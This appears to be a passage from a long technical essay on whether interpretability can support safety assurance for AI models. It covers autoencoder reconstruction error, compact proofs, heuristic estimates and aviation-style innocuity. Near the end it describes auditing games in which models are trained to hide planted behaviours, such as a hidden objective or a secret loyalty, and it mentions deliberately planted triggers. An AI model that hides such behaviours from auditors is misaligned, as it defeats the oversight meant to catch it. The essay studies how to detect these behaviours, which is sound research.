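One source of the unexplained part is the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. Each of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features left up to 35 per cent unexplained. The unexplained share also varies between layers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) puts it at 7 to 18 per cent in some earlier layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, and at 1 to 3 per cent in some later ones.

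In an attribution graph, the error nodes that represent the unexplained part have no description, and nobody can trace a path back past one. Researchers also prune connections that matter little individually, and they set aside weak activations when they explain neurons directly.

Most graphs also leave attention patterns unexplained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that a later method traces part of what determines where attention heads read from. The method rarely produces simple circuits, though, because the computation is spread across heads.

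Rare inputs are another source of unexplained behavior. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to contain a feature for it. The features missing from a dictionary are therefore more likely to concern things that seldom come up.

Some omissions cause no error. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers trained transcoders on a small logical model whose mechanism they already knew. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. If a language model works out a capital by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, such a shortcut would run straight from Dallas to Austin. The Texas step would be missing from the graph, and no error node would mark the gap.

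### What the error contains

Some researchers call the unexplained part of a network its dark matter, after the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of interpretability, has said that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In October 2026, the newsletter Hyperdimensional contrasted his remark with Cammarata's optimism.

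Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to calculate the error from the model's activations with a fixed set of weights, which they fitted on 150,000 activations and checked on another 97,000. The calculation, which would fail if the error were random noise, accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size. For the full error, including its direction, it accounted for 15 to 72 per cent, typically about half.

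The predictable half of the error suggests that autoencoders consistently miss certain directions, some of which a larger dictionary could learn. The unpredictable half seems harder to reduce. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes in the middle layers, keeping the number of active features about the same. As the dictionaries grew, the predictable error shrank, but the unpredictable error remained a roughly constant share of the variance. For example, if a small dictionary leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, half of it predictable, a much larger one might cut the predictable part from 15 per cent to 5 but would still leave the other 15.

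In some other layers, the unpredictable part fell slightly. The researchers had to extrapolate beyond the largest dictionaries available, so they cannot rule out that it would eventually shrink with larger ones. But a better procedure for choosing which features to activate barely changed it either.

Both parts of the error affect the model's output. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the rebuilt version and then restored one part of the error, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other, and its features were slightly harder to label. These small differences fit with the unpredictable part containing fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show what else it contains.

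Researchers have disagreed about whether autoencoder errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, one study found that these errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies replaced the random changes with differences between pairs of real activations, and the gap disappeared. The model seems sensitive to any change that resembles real text, including autoencoder errors.

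Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same word fragments as smaller ones. An engineer could use this to mark the kinds of text where a recovered design is least reliable.

Average error is a poor guide to worst-case error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a search for inputs on which autoencoders for GPT-2 performed badly, and the gap between model and explanation grew in later layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the average error was lowest in later layers. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and one measured a share of the variance while the other measured an absolute gap. But an engineer who chose the layer with the lowest average error could be choosing one with a high worst-case error.

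### Why an average cannot rule out a rare fault

Suppose a hypothetical model has an average loss of 2 nats, and its residual contains a behaviour that adds 10 nats of loss on one word fragment in a million. This is a severe error, because it makes the correct fragment about 22,000 times less likely, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 0.002 per cent. Yet the behaviour raises the average loss by only 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats.

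Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9 per cent rise in loss after silencing weak activations. On a loss of 2, that is 0.058 nats, or 5,800 times the loss added by one such fault. A design that matches the model to within 0.058 nats could therefore miss thousands of different faults of this kind. A service that generates a billion fragments a day would produce each fault about 1,000 times a day.

A tester who samples three million fragments has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one instance of the fault, but will notice it only by examining fragments one by one. If the fault depends on a condition that never occurs in the test texts, it adds nothing to the average, however many fragments the tester samples. Reporting the worst error along with the average would help, but errors on inputs outside the sample could be larger. The completeness test has the same limitation.

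Loss also measures how surprising a text is, not how much harm it does. A model that writes "always" instead of "never" in a safety instruction gets only one word wrong, so its average loss may barely change even though the mistake could be dangerous. A mathematical guarantee about average loss, such as the one in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), has the same limitation. Someone could also deliberately hide a fault in a model so that it appears only under unusual conditions.

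### How understood parts combine

Nanda's worry about neurons that are harmless alone but dangerous together also applies to the rules in ordinary software. Suppose the van's speed limiter keeps using the last speed it received if both sensors stop sending readings. Another rule gives the driver full torque up to 86 km/h. Both rules are sensible and correctly described. But if a loose cable cuts off both sensors at 40 km/h, the software keeps using 40, and the van can accelerate past 86 km/h. A reviewer would find this only by reading the two rules together.

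Neural networks have many such interactions because neurons have thresholds. For example, a neuron might output max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the strengths of two features. If one feature is at 1 and the other at 0, the output is 0, but if both are at 1, it is 0.5. A researcher who tests each feature alone measures no effect, and would wrongly predict no effect for the pair by adding the two results.

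*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures how inaccurate such sums are in practice. Researchers changed the strengths of several features together while a model answered questions from a knowledge test, and tried to predict the combined effect from experiments that changed fewer features. Adding up the effects of single features left a residual score of 0.64, where zero would mean a perfect prediction. Including the effects of pairs lowered it to 0.39, so pairs matter a great deal, and larger combinations seem to matter too.

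The researchers also compared six autoencoders trained at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model. Across 1,800 results for each of three simple language behaviours, the autoencoders' reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often predictions about combined features got the direction of the effect wrong. A measure designed for combined effects had a stronger but still modest correlation (0.27 to 0.43). A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an engineer can predict what features do together. Reconstruction error remains a standard measure of completeness because, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's features with.

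Large weights between features that are never active together in ordinary text cause a similar problem. A paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes them as interference weights, which are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A reviewer cannot easily tell whether such a connection is useful. If an unusual input activates both features, the connection could have an effect that never appeared in ordinary text.

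Finally, the unexplained part may contain a second route to a behaviour that researchers have already explained. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers extracted 20-neuron circuits for 16 prompts written like simple children's stories. On average, the circuits alone reproduced the model's probability for the expected word almost exactly, and removing them typically cut that probability to about an eighth of its original value. But on five of the prompts, more than a fifth of the probability remained, and for some of these the researchers attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same word. An engineer who disabled only the known circuit to stop the model from producing that word would leave another route open.

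### Innocuity, a test from aviation

A residual would need the property that aviation engineers call innocuity. In 2015 the FAA began work on a short set of "overarching properties" that would be enough to justify approving a product for use on an aircraft. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway 2019), a NASA document that is not official guidance, explains the three that resulted. Intent means that the written record of what the product should do captures what the people responsible need. Correctness means that the product does what the record calls for under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the record does not call for has "no unacceptable impact".

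An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which is the analysis of what could fail and how serious the consequences would be. That assessment has to address the whole product, including the parts nobody needs. Daw and Holloway stress that "innocuity" is only a label, so this definition applies, not the everyday sense of "harmless".

Holloway gives two reasons for allowing extra parts. Developers often reuse components but need only some of their functions, and design decisions can create requirements that don't come from the original needs. Once structural coverage reveals the van's leftover service mode, the engineers could remove it or show that nothing on a production van can send the signal that triggers it.

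Innocuity is a promising standard for a language model because it only requires showing that the unexplained part of the model cannot cause certain outcomes, without having to explain that part. An engineer would need a list of unacceptable effects, a stated range of conditions, and a reason why the unexplained part cannot produce any of those effects under those conditions. A high percentage of explained variance does not provide that reason.

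The extra part is also harder to identify in a trained model. The van's service mode has its own lines of code, but the same weights in a model can take part in both described and undescribed computations. An engineer may therefore be unable to isolate and examine the part that the requirements do not call for.

### Limiting what the residual can do

One response is to accept the unexplained part and limit its effect. In the two-step check, this means proving a limit on the error ε that is small enough that the requirement still holds. Researchers can sometimes prove such a limit for a small network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the gap for the later layers of GPT-2 was arguably too large for the explanation to be meaningful.

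Engineers can also limit the effect from outside the model. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the overarching properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the researchers assumed that a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy.

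If a single network gives a wrong answer on a normal image, there is nothing to check that answer against. The design therefore has three perception systems, with cameras on the nose and both wings. If their corrections all disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system announces a failure. Innocuity here depends on the rest of the aircraft catching the network's mistakes, not on understanding what happens inside it. Paul and colleagues leave open whether their arguments could include some explanation of the network's design.

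This approach suits a component with a narrow job. Three position estimates are easy to compare, although networks trained on similar images might make the same mistake. With a general-purpose language model, two good answers to a question may differ completely, so disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault. Limiting what the model can do, for example by denying it access to a payment system, reduces the harm from a fault but also makes the model less useful.

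### Running the model without the residual

Another response is to delete the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out and use only the rest. The design then describes everything that runs, so nobody has to estimate how far the original model departs from it.

Removing the unexplained part of a model lowers its performance, which fell much further in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model than when Tigges and colleagues silenced weak neuron activations. A developer whose competitors sell the full model would have little reason to accept a noticeable loss of quality.

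Deletion can also remove valuable features. The features that make a model refuse an unusual dangerous request or identify an uncommon drug interaction may be rare and weakly active, so deleting them would have little effect on the average loss. The reduced model therefore needs its own tests.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues tried to leave less unexplained from the start. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which left far fewer routes to trace.

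They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance.

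The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so even this description of one task leaves out most of what its parts connect to.

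Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text to measure how deeply the lists are nested. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. The researchers also caused an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. Understanding the circuit led them to faults on inputs that their original tests did not include, which is what a reviewer would hope for from a design.

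Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar capability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to interpret but less capable, while making it larger with the same number of non-zero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading commercial model. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that zero weights guarantee no interference weights, but at "a terrible cost" in training.

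Later work supports part of the case. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model used for comparison. The zeros need no explanation. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes weight-sparse training at about 416 million parameters, with 25 to 90 per cent of the weights set to zero. Even at 90 per cent, about 42 million weights remain. Conclusions about the circuits also depended on the method of extracting and comparing them.

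Setting weights to zero after ordinary training seems to work less well. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from an image-recognition model did not simplify its computation. After 90 per cent of the weights were removed, the circuits contained a larger share of the model's units than before and were slightly less faithful.

The most serious challenge is that the circuits may not match the model's true computations. In a February 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results and presented evidence of such a mismatch. Gao and colleagues had already warned that fixing parts at their average activation is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing. A small circuit can solve a task that the model normally solves another way, and the real mechanism is then in the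 residual.

For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. In a small experiment, they changed a sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and transferred the change to its dense partner, which became much more likely to write a single mark. To save computing power, they propose limiting this method to a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal. The sparse model would be a recovered design for the dense one, and any computation that the translations failed to capture would be a new residual.

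## Turning an explanation into a proof or a bound

An engineer could try to prove a limit on how far a model can depart from its recovered design. Such a proof would cover every input in a stated set, whereas ablation and patching test an explanation only on the inputs researchers run. So far researchers have turned recovered mechanisms into proofs only for very small networks. A proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, and these assumptions accumulate in larger networks.

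### Proofs about the surroundings of an example

Computer scientists already prove statements about neural networks, in a field called neural network verification. Cheng and colleagues did so for their driving networks. Most of the field's proofs, though, concern small changes to one known input. For an image x that the network correctly labels i, the usual statement is

F_i(x′) − F_j(x′) > 0 for every other label j and every x′ within r of x

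Here F_i is the network's score for label i, and "within r" means that no pixel differs from the original by more than r. Suppose x is a handwritten 1 and r is 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the statement holds, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 cannot make the network read another digit. A program such as Marabou translates the network into equations and inequalities, with each neuron either on or off, and searches for an image that makes the statement false. If it rules out every such image, it has proved the statement.

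Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification", because it requires only that the network treat the surroundings of an example like the example itself. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the certified surroundings of the training images contained none of the test images. For instance, one training image of a 1 has an altered copy, at a distance of 0.2, that the network reads as an 8. Any certified region around this image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, but a genuine 1 from the test set lies farther away.

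The problem is worse for text because there is no agreed measure of distance between sentences. Geng and colleagues ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same. A requirement on a language model's general behaviour also has to hold for prompts unlike any example anyone has collected.

Their alternative takes the specification from inside the network. They find which neurons are consistently on or off across nearly all training images of a digit, then prove that the network gives the same label to every image that produces this pattern. The patterns covered up to 84 per cent of the test images. Looser patterns fit more images of the intended digit but also more images of other digits. The loosest pattern for 0 fitted 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and 20 images of other digits, while a stricter one fitted 775 zeros and one image of another digit.

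However, a proof of this kind shows only that the network will label an image as a 1, not that the image shows a 1. One test image fits the pattern for 1 although its official label is 7. Geng and colleagues take this as a sign that the data can be wrong. They may be right, but the proof cannot show this because they derived the specification from the network, just as the engineer in the van example derived a requirement from the faulty code.

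### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from a requirement defined independently of the network, which is that the model should output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The model has a single attention head and no neuron blocks. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. On average, the copies gave the right answer on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

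Each proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type. The other is the record of this calculation for one particular model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

The brute-force proof requires no understanding of the model. It runs the model on all 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations.

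Shorter proofs use the mechanism. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight for each increase of 1, then copies the number with the most weight to the output. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 31, the 40 receives about 68,000 times the weight of the 31. If the 31 were a 39, the 40 would receive only about 3.4 times its weight, so the hard cases are sequences where another number is close to the largest.

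The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers does no more damage than the most distracting one alone. The proof certifies the sequence 12, 40, 7, 31 by checking sequences that keep 40 as the largest number and 31 as the last, and fill the other places with 40s and copies of a single number from the original. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original right. The proof handles the last number separately because the model makes its prediction at that position.

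This reduces the count. Let m be the largest number in a sequence. If the last number is also m, the other three places hold either only m, or one, two or three copies of one of the m smaller numbers, which makes 1 + 3m cases. If the last number is smaller, which allows m choices, at least one of the other places must hold m. That leaves room for at most two copies of a third number, so each choice gives 1 + 2m cases. The total is

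(1 + 3m) + m(1 + 2m) = 1 + 4m + 2m²

For m = 40, this is 3,361 cases. The total for all m from 0 to 63 is 178,816, about one ninety-fourth of the full list. The proof assumes the worst order of the first three numbers each time instead of trying every order. It also computes the effect of each part of the model once and reuses the result, so it reduces the arithmetic by far more than 94-fold.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average accuracy guaranteed |
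|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9 per cent |
| Three numbers at a time (cubic) | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3 per cent |
| Two numbers at a time (sub-cubic) | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2 per cent |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to look up to predict the model's behaviour, if the explanation describes the model's structure correctly. For brute force, these are the model's scores for each of 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

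The cubic proof still works on longer sequences. With 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

### What a guarantee of 95 per cent leaves open

A proven accuracy of 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the proof does not certify the answer. The model gets nearly all of them right, but each one still counts as a possible error. This proof therefore cannot show that the model meets a requirement that it "shall never" output the wrong number, even though the model's mechanism is simple and correct.

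Gross and colleagues prove results for separate groups of sequences and then combine them. An engineer can therefore see which groups the proof certifies completely and test the rest directly, which a single average would not allow. Gross and colleagues treat the model's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. They expect existing methods to account for the rounding, but leave this for later work.

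### Paying for shortness

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of them variants of the sub-cubic one, and ran them on all 151 models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, because each simplification discards some information about the model and the proof must then cover the worst case.

Understanding a model can recover part of the loss. Suppose two parts of a model contribute to its margin, the amount by which the right answer beats the best wrong one. If the last number is A, the first part contributes 10 and the second contributes 0 on average. If it is B, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 10 on average. A third number shifts the second part's contribution by up to 1 in either direction, so the margin is always at least 9. But a proof that adds the worst value of each part gives a lower bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines the first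 part's worst case (B) with the second part's worst case (A). That bound doesn't show that the right answer wins. If the proof adds the second part's average to the first part's contribution before taking the worst case, it gets 10 for both A and B, and subtracting 1 for the third number gives a bound of 9.

That step works only if somebody knows that the third number has little effect. Without that step, the average guarantee of the sub-cubic proof fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

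Gross and colleagues therefore propose grading explanations by the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee. Among proofs of one type, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

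A proof is also stricter than the completeness test, because it must hold even when the unexplained part of the model takes the most damaging values, while the test uses typical ones.

### Errors with no structure

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The model decides which number to attend to by multiplying several tables of weights, each of which is a much simpler table plus a small remainder that looks like noise. When the researchers replaced the tables one by one and bounded the effect of the remainders, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the tables in full avoided this problem but lost the reduction in computation.

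Suppose twenty parts of a model each add an error of up to 0.1, in either direction, to a score that can safely be off by 1.0. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way and add up to 2.0, so the proof fails. If each error is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1 regardless of the others, the total is typically about 0.45 and exceeds 1.0 only about 1.2 per cent of the time. A proof can use this fact only if someone first shows why the errors don't line up.

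Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't accumulate, and that they just happen not to. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle. A frontier model passes its activations through dozens of layers, each of which can amplify the errors of the one before. It is still unclear whether the approach can be extended to larger models, and Gross and colleagues think this depends mostly on whether researchers can understand such models accurately.

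### Adding on a clock, and shuffling five objects

The model that finds the largest number has no neuron blocks, which do much of a language model's computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer network with 512 neurons that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what the neurons take in and what they produce, but had established the link between the two only by running the network on every input.

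Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, whose height depends on the two numbers to be added, a and b, while the neuron's weights set the width. For a candidate answer c, the exact area is

(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The cosine is largest when c equals a + b on the clock, so the right answer gets the highest score.

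The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far a rectangle of a given width can be from the true area. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons and covers every pair of numbers. In the model the researchers examined most closely, they could guarantee an error of no more than 48 to 70 per cent of the area, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The guarantee is loose because gaps and overlaps between neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and nobody has found a way to account for this with little computation. The guarantee also covers only one step in the computation and doesn't establish the network's accuracy.

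The work showed, as earlier explanations had not, that the main calculation is weak for certain pairs of numbers and that the neurons compensate by using a second frequency, double the first.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied proofs to the case that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, in which two teams published incompatible explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible pairs as inputs. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked and wrote a program, the verifier, that uses this new explanation to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach.

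The verifier works much like the two-step check. It builds an idealised network from the explanation, and this network serves as the recovered design D. It then calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network and bounds the error ε, which is how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and no score is off by more than 2, it still leads by at least 1 in the real network.

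The verifier was three times as fast as running every input, but that speedup matters little for a network with 14,400 possible inputs. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for only 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

The verifier is also sound, meaning it never returns a number higher than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A false explanation can therefore lead to a weaker guarantee but not a false one. This reduces the worry about networks with several valid explanations.

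### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, now pursues a less strict alternative called a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it follows a model's structure step by step. Where a proof would have to assume the worst, a heuristic argument assumes that two quantities are independent until someone shows that they are not. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). If one neuron is active on 1 prompt in 100 and another on 1 in 50, the default estimate is that both are active on 1 in 5,000. An analyst who then learns that both respond to legal text raises the estimate. In the example with twenty errors, the heuristic argument gives the 1.2 per cent, while the proof gives nothing.

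Typical-case estimates are less certain than proofs, because a later discovery can overturn an estimate but not a valid proof. Gross and colleagues suggest such estimates as a way around structureless error.

ARC is particularly interested in estimating the probability of rare outputs, which sampling does badly. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two internal conditions hold together, and one holds on 1 prompt in 100,000 and the other on 1 in 10,000. A tester can measure each rate with a few million prompts. If the conditions are independent, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in a billion for the harmful behavior, which would take billions of prompts to observe directly.

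If the two conditions tend to occur together, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the estimate. Someone who planted a hidden trigger could deliberately link them. Such an estimate is therefore only as reliable as the search for hidden connections, and an engineer who used it in place of a proven ε would need to know how thorough that search was.

### Models too small to be this hard

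In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC counts a model as explained when someone can estimate its performance by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on examples. ARC compares such an estimate with one from sampling, using the same computing budget for both, to see which is closer to the true performance. It conjectures that, given suitable hints about a model's structure, some method of reasoning from the parameters can always match or beat sampling.

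The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The formula that determines its choice depends on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions the formula is always right. In the other two it weighs the numbers almost equally, to within one part in 2,048, and is wrong only in a thin wedge where the numbers nearly tie. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Computing this estimate takes only a handful of operations, while matching it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

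ARC also has a stricter test called surprise accounting. Each fact that the explanation takes from the parameters is scored in bits, according to how surprising it would be in a random network. A sign that could have been plus or minus counts as one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 counts as eleven. The total for the 10-parameter network was about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to train it, and judges that the 10-parameter network plausibly passes. An explanation that merely lists what the network does in every region would fail for a deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

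ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. The next network it studied in depth has 432 parameters and does the same for ten numbers, with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC identified the roles of 5 of its 16 neurons. Some of these compute the largest number seen so far with one number left out. If the number left out is the largest, the result is the second-largest. For example, leaving 9 out of 3, 9 and 5 gives 5. ARC also built a network by hand on this principle that reaches 99 per cent.

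The researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons, 11 in all, to those of the handmade one. These 11 are more densely connected, and the researchers could not account for the errors in their approximations. By contrast, running the network on a sample of 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's vice-president of research still described this target as "surprisingly difficult" (Hilton, 2026).

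These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to prove things about a commercial language model, which has billions of parameters and can easily do the tasks in question. Large models may still be explainable in other useful ways, because ARC asks for an account that predicts a network's performance, and an engineer needs much less than that to locate a faulty mechanism.

ARC also doesn't expect people to do this work by hand. It is looking for an algorithm that would produce estimates for networks of any size, and says its approach may not count as interpretability. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the aim is to use such explanations to detect and address misalignment, and calls the plan an ambitious bet. If the plan succeeds, an engineer might get a reliable estimate without a design that anyone can read, and would have to trust the algorithm.

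### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most demanding use of proof. The proposal requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

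For the van, the specification might be that its speed never exceeds 90 km/h, and the world model would describe the engine, the sensors and the road. If the world model contains only flat roads, the verifier can correctly prove that the van meets the specification, since the limiter cuts the torque in time. But the proof doesn't cover hills, and on a long descent the van exceeds 90 km/h even with no torque.

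Critics object that nobody can yet write a requirement about real-world harm in this form. For a language model, the specification would have to define harm mathematically, and the world model would have to predict what people do with the text they read. Salay and Czarnecki found that nobody can write a complete specification even for a pedestrian, and "does not mislead the user" is harder to define. Geng and colleagues add that writing a proper specification for a network's inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the original problem.

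The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. "Output the largest of four numbers" is a complete specification. Engineers can also state exactly that generated code must never write outside its own memory, or that a system must never make a payment above a fixed sum. In the last two cases, the proof can be about the generated code or the payment software, and doesn't need to explain what happens inside the model.

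An engineer could instead write a formal requirement about the model's internals, for example that a feature labelled "refuse" must be active whenever one labelled "weapons" is. This requirement needs no mathematical definition of harm, and a verifier could in principle check it. But it would again depend on unreliable labels, since a prompt about weapons that did not activate the "weapons" feature would satisfy the requirement whatever the model answered.

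## What inspection of internals has found in audits

Nobody can yet prove a useful bound on the errors of a commercial language model, but a partial explanation of the model may still help an engineer find faults. Reading the van's code, for example, would have revealed the wrong sensor rule that no test drive exposed. Researchers have tried this mostly on models in which they planted a fault, but Anthropic has also examined the internals of its commercial models. In both cases, inspection is worth the effort only if it finds something that testing the outputs missed.

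### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a behaviour that it does not reveal under ordinary questioning, and an auditor tries to identify the behaviour. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since announced an open replication of that model.

Researchers know the answer in the game, unlike in a real audit, so they can measure how much a tool helps by running the same auditor with and without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls the difference in success rate uplift. If an auditor identifies the behaviour in 20 of 50 models by prompting alone, and in 26 with a tool, the uplift is 12 percentage points.

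*AuditBench* (2026) is the broadest comparison of tools. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an autonomous AI agent different sets of tools to investigate the models. White-box tools, which read a model's internals, helped in some cases, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only prompts and outputs. The most effective of these had other models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

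Some tools that did well on their own did not improve the agent's results. This could be a weakness of the agent, since an auditor has to know which reading to trust and what to try next. Even so, these results favour output testing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly reports that attempts to use feature dictionaries for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

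Newer white-box tools may do better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-English questions about activations. An auditor can give an oracle a suspect model's activations and ask what the model is hiding. On models that kept secrets, the oracles outperformed every other interpretability tool in the comparison, even though the secrets differed greatly from the oracles' training tasks. On models that had become broadly misaligned through narrow training, the oracles only matched the other tools. Outperforming other interpretability tools is also easier than outperforming a good set of prompts.

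Another limitation of auditing games is that every model in them has a hidden behaviour, so any tool's alarm on AuditBench would be right. Hidden behaviours may be rare among ordinary models, so most alarms there could be false, for the same reason that the judge of neuron descriptions would wrongly flag far more passages than it correctly caught.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can leave traces an auditor can read without knowing the training data or guessing the right prompt.

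The method compares the fine-tuned model with the model it came from. The researchers ran both on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five word fragments. They then calculated, separately for each of the five positions,

δ̄ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

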